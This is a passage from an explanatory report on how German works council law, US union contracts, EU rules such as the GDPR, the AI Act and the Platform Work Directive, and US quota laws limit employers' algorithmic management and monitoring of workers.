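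According to the law firm Freshfields, Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any system that could monitor employees, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. A German employer that buys software to assign work therefore has to negotiate at the start about any records it could later use to discipline employees.

The right has limits. In a 2024 case before the Hamburg Labour Court, an employer had let staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own accounts. The works council lost, essentially because the employer couldn't see what employees did in those accounts.

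A guide for employers from CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, lists other council rights, which vary in strength. Section 80 lets a council bring in outside experts at the employer's expense. Section 90 gives the council only a right to be informed and consulted about how technology changes jobs and working conditions. Section 95 requires the council's agreement on guidelines for choosing whom to hire, promote or transfer. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) gives the example of a tool that filters employees to decide whom to make redundant.

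A German works council can therefore influence some targets. Section 87 also covers bonus rates and the timing of shifts, so a call-centre operator would have to negotiate with the council before letting a sentiment score change agents' pay. A target with no bonus attached is harder for the council to influence, though it may be able to control the data managers need to enforce the target.

Workers can also lose power in ways that rules about monitoring don't cover. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, divides the introduction of algorithmic management into setting goals, producing data and using it. In the logistics case he examined, managers did not set out to create a surveillance system, but the system concentrated knowledge among fewer people and left workers with less power. A council that bargained only over who could see individual records might have missed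 this. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) recommends involving workers earlier, including in decisions about how much weight their interests get against cost and productivity. In the hotel example, attendants would then help decide whether sharing the checkouts is worth two extra minutes per room.

*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils' attempts to influence AI tools in three German information and communications technology companies. It complements the laboratory experiment by looking at real tools. But all three companies had a works council, so the comparison can help explain why some councils have more influence than others but can't show what would have happened without one. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which describes a new project on German works councils, calls the effect of worker voice on AI adoption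 "largely unstudied".

Many German care workers are also outside this system because the Works Constitution Act does not apply to church-run charities. These charities are among the country's largest care employers and have their own, often weaker, form of staff representation.

### What American contracts say

American workers mostly have to win such rights through a union contract. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. Of these, 38% said their contract had at least one clause about automated management or monitoring, 42% did not know, and 20% chose none of the clauses listed.

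Notice of new monitoring was the most common clause, at 23%. Eighteen percent said their employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12% said they could correct the data. Most members with any clause reported only one or two. These figures show what members believed about their contracts. Since so many did not know, the true share with a clause could be well above 38%.

Members whose contracts had a clause were more likely to report that they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. The clauses may have caused this, or active unions may both win clauses and keep members informed. Contracts were about seven percentage points more likely to include a clause if the union had prepared to strike, and likewise if it had let members attend the bargaining.

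The survey shows little sign that unions are catching up with the technology. Members with contracts from 2024 or 2025 were less likely to report a clause (36%) than those with contracts from 2021 or earlier (51%). Members in education and retail were among the least likely to report one.

The six clauses on the survey's list covered notice, explanation, limits on data collection, access to data, correction and the right to dispute a decision. None concerned the target itself. With notice and a right of correction, Ana would know that the hotel's room-assignment program was coming and could fix a wrong time, but the program could still give her every checkout.

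The Center for American Progress describes union contracts that prevent job losses or give workers part of the benefit when AI raises productivity. Hotel contracts have long limited how many rooms an attendant must clean. According to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*, the attendants' union, UNITE HERE, has run a technology programme since 2018 because it wants workers involved in developing and introducing new tools.

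### What European law reaches

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the widest reach of the EU's rules, since almost any algorithmic management uses personal data. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that the EU's top court interpreted this restriction broadly in a 2023 case about a bank loan. The court held that the software had made the decision when it produced the credit score, because bank staff had no meaningful effect on the outcome. An employer that always follows a program's suggestions on promotion may therefore be breaking the law, even if a manager signs the form.

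Regulators and courts have enforced these rights. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each over systems that scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or chance to challenge the results. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to remove drivers was merely symbolic. These cases gave workers better grounds to challenge decisions, but a company can still set a delivery target too high even if it fully explains the target.

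The AI Act classes most AI that carries out an employer's functions as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using one. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

Even then, the Act will have two gaps. OnLabor notes an exemption for systems that do not significantly affect a human's decision, for instance because they only prepare it. The Act also does not cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. A program that counts scans per hour and ranks the results may be simple arithmetic, so the Act might not cover a system much like the one that gets Amazon's pickers written up.

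One part of the Act goes further than requiring notice and has applied since February 2025. It bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover software that analyses only the words in a transcript. It could cover some kinds of sentiment analysis that British call centres use, but it does not protect British workers because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

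The EU has also loosened some rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that the EU removed machinery from the AI Act's high-risk rules in May 2026. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the separate law on machinery. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI system fails to detect one of the driver's colleagues and does not brake, leaving no record to show whether the driver was at fault.

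### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get their work through apps, such as delivery riders and some cleaners and care workers. It gives them the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions. It also bans platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This ban covers the targets platforms set, so a delivery time that forces a rider to run red lights could be illegal even if the platform explains it well. Courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue.

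Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania did so in time, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about half of the remaining countries were still debating legislation on the eve of the deadline. Because a directive binds states, workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country passes a law.

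The directive does not protect a picker who works directly for a warehouse company. She has to rely on broader rules, including a 1989 EU directive on health and safety that requires employers to adapt work to the individual, particularly to reduce monotonous work and work at a fixed pace. That principle would support many complaints about targets, but it sets no numerical limit that an inspector could check against a scanner's records.

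The European Commission is planning a Quality Jobs Act that could extend rules on algorithmic management to ordinary employment. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* called for legislation in December 2025. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work European Commission keeps its intentions vague* reports that the Commission promised to respond with a legislative act once it had consulted employers and unions. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reports that the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several laws.

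At the end of November 2026, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, still hoped that the Commission would adopt the act in early December. Parliament and the member states would then still have to agree on it. For the Platform Work Directive, five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the deadline, which most countries missed.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require employers to assess risks to health and autonomy, and to suspend systems that cause harm. They also want collective bargaining to cover a system's design, because telling workers about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

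### Quotas in American law

Several American states regulate warehouse targets directly. California's law, which took effect in January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota and of the penalty for missing it. Employers may not discipline a worker for missing a quota that prevents her from taking breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety law. Workers can ask for their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. Washington's took effect in July 2024.

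These laws do not set a maximum pace. A quota of 450 items an hour is legal if workers can meet it while taking their breaks and following safety rules. The laws would not have required Amazon to adopt its own researchers' limit of 1,940 items a shift unless a regulator could prove that a faster pace broke safety law. Washington's regulator tried to prove that Amazon's pace was dangerous, but it lost the case.

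Even a requirement to put quotas in writing can cause trouble for an employer. In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it assessed workers against their colleagues. The commissioner considered that system the kind of quota the law was meant to cover. A worker who has to stay out of the slowest 5% can't know in advance how many items will be enough. If the commissioner's view prevails, Amazon would have to tell workers the number they must reach or stop disciplining them for falling short.

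Los Angeles went further for hotels. A 2022 ordinance limits how much floor area an attendant has to clean in a day, and lowers the limit if she has many checkouts. A hotel that exceeds the limit must pay her double for the whole day. For an attendant on $20 an hour, that adds $160 to an eight-hour shift. Cleaning each of 16 rooms two minutes faster saves less than $11 in wages, so the hotel director would want his program to assign rooms within the limit.

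Newer American laws on AI mostly concern notice and discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate. In 2025, California legislators passed a bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have required human review of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss someone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Arria (2026), in *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers*, reported in July that state legislatures were scrambling to deal with AI surveillance of workers.

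Federal law has changed less. Senators introduced a national version of the warehouse laws in 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Mateescu and colleagues write that the Trump administration treats limits on technology companies as an obstacle to innovation and has tried to block state rules on AI.

The main rules differ in how close they come to the target:

| Rule | Who benefits | Main requirement | Effect on the target |
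|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Nearly all workers in the EU | Transparency and limits on fully automated decisions | None directly |
| AI Act's high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Workers in the EU whose employers use high-risk AI | Risk management, notice and human oversight | Little |
| Platform Work Directive | App-based workers in the EU | Explanation and human review | Bans undue pressure |
| German works council law | Employees with a works council | Agreement on monitoring and bonus rates | Depends on the bargain |
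| California's warehouse law | Workers in large warehouses | Written quotas | Protects breaks and safety, with no maximum pace |
| Los Angeles hotel ordinance | Hotel room attendants | Double pay above a daily limit | Makes a high target expensive |

### Cost, delay and flexibility

Employers object that consultation delays useful tools. The strength of this objection depends on who gains from the tool. The monitoring tool in the cleaner example saved the employer $3 an hour and cost the cleaner $4 an hour. If bargaining delayed it by six months for 20 cleaners working 1,000 hours each, the employer would miss out on $60,000 in savings and the cleaners would avoid $80,000 in costs. Delaying an assistant like the one the American support agents used could hurt the company, its customers and many of the agents.

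It would make sense to bargain longest over tools that can hurt workers, but it may be hard to write a legal rule that identifies them. The German test is whether a system could monitor employees. Almost any software that logs its use could, including the support agents' assistant. A narrower test based on the employer's intentions would miss tools that managers later use to discipline workers.

Employers may also worry about losing flexibility. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) warns them that a bad agreement can lock them into terms that are hard to uphold. It recommends writing agreements for categories of AI use instead of named products, since companies often replace products. The employer would then not have to renegotiate after every update. This would also suit the works council if the category limited what managers may do with the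 data, but a vague category could let in a tool that the council would have refused.

A fixed limit on work can also become outdated. If new software groups an attendant's rooms along one corridor, she may be able to clean more rooms without extra effort, but a strict limit would prevent the hotel from benefiting. The contract could allow both sides to review the limit after such a change and keep the old limit in force until they agree. This protects the attendants better than letting the hotel raise the number first and discuss it later.

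There is little evidence on cost. Employers have to pay for meetings, experts whom a German council brings in, and documents that regulators require. Newsom objected that California's bill placed broad restrictions even on employers using harmless tools. His complaint was reasonable, since the bill covered everything from scheduling software to automated dismissal, but it doesn't show what compliance would have cost.

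However, the same CHRO Association toolkit reports that acceptance is higher and workflows are smoother when works councils help introduce AI, and it advises companies to involve them early. The association represents employers, so it has little reason to exaggerate the benefits of a veto. But councils may get involved early mainly at firms where they already get on well with management, and the introduction might have gone smoothly at those firms anyway.

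Employers can also avoid a strict agreement by moving the work. For example, a telecoms company that agrees to limits on call scoring can send the calls to a contractor whose agents have no such agreement. Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and her co-authors find that negotiations over AI are more effective where employers can't easily avoid agreements, workers have a collective voice, and unions include people in less secure jobs.

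Home care jobs can't move abroad because aides work in clients' homes. But an agency that pays for aides' travel time or hires more coordinators can lose business to one that does neither. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes industry-wide bargaining and boards that set standards for every employer in an industry. Such a board could require every home care agency to count travel time when its software matches aides to shifts, though it would also have to persuade Medicaid to pay for the extra minutes.
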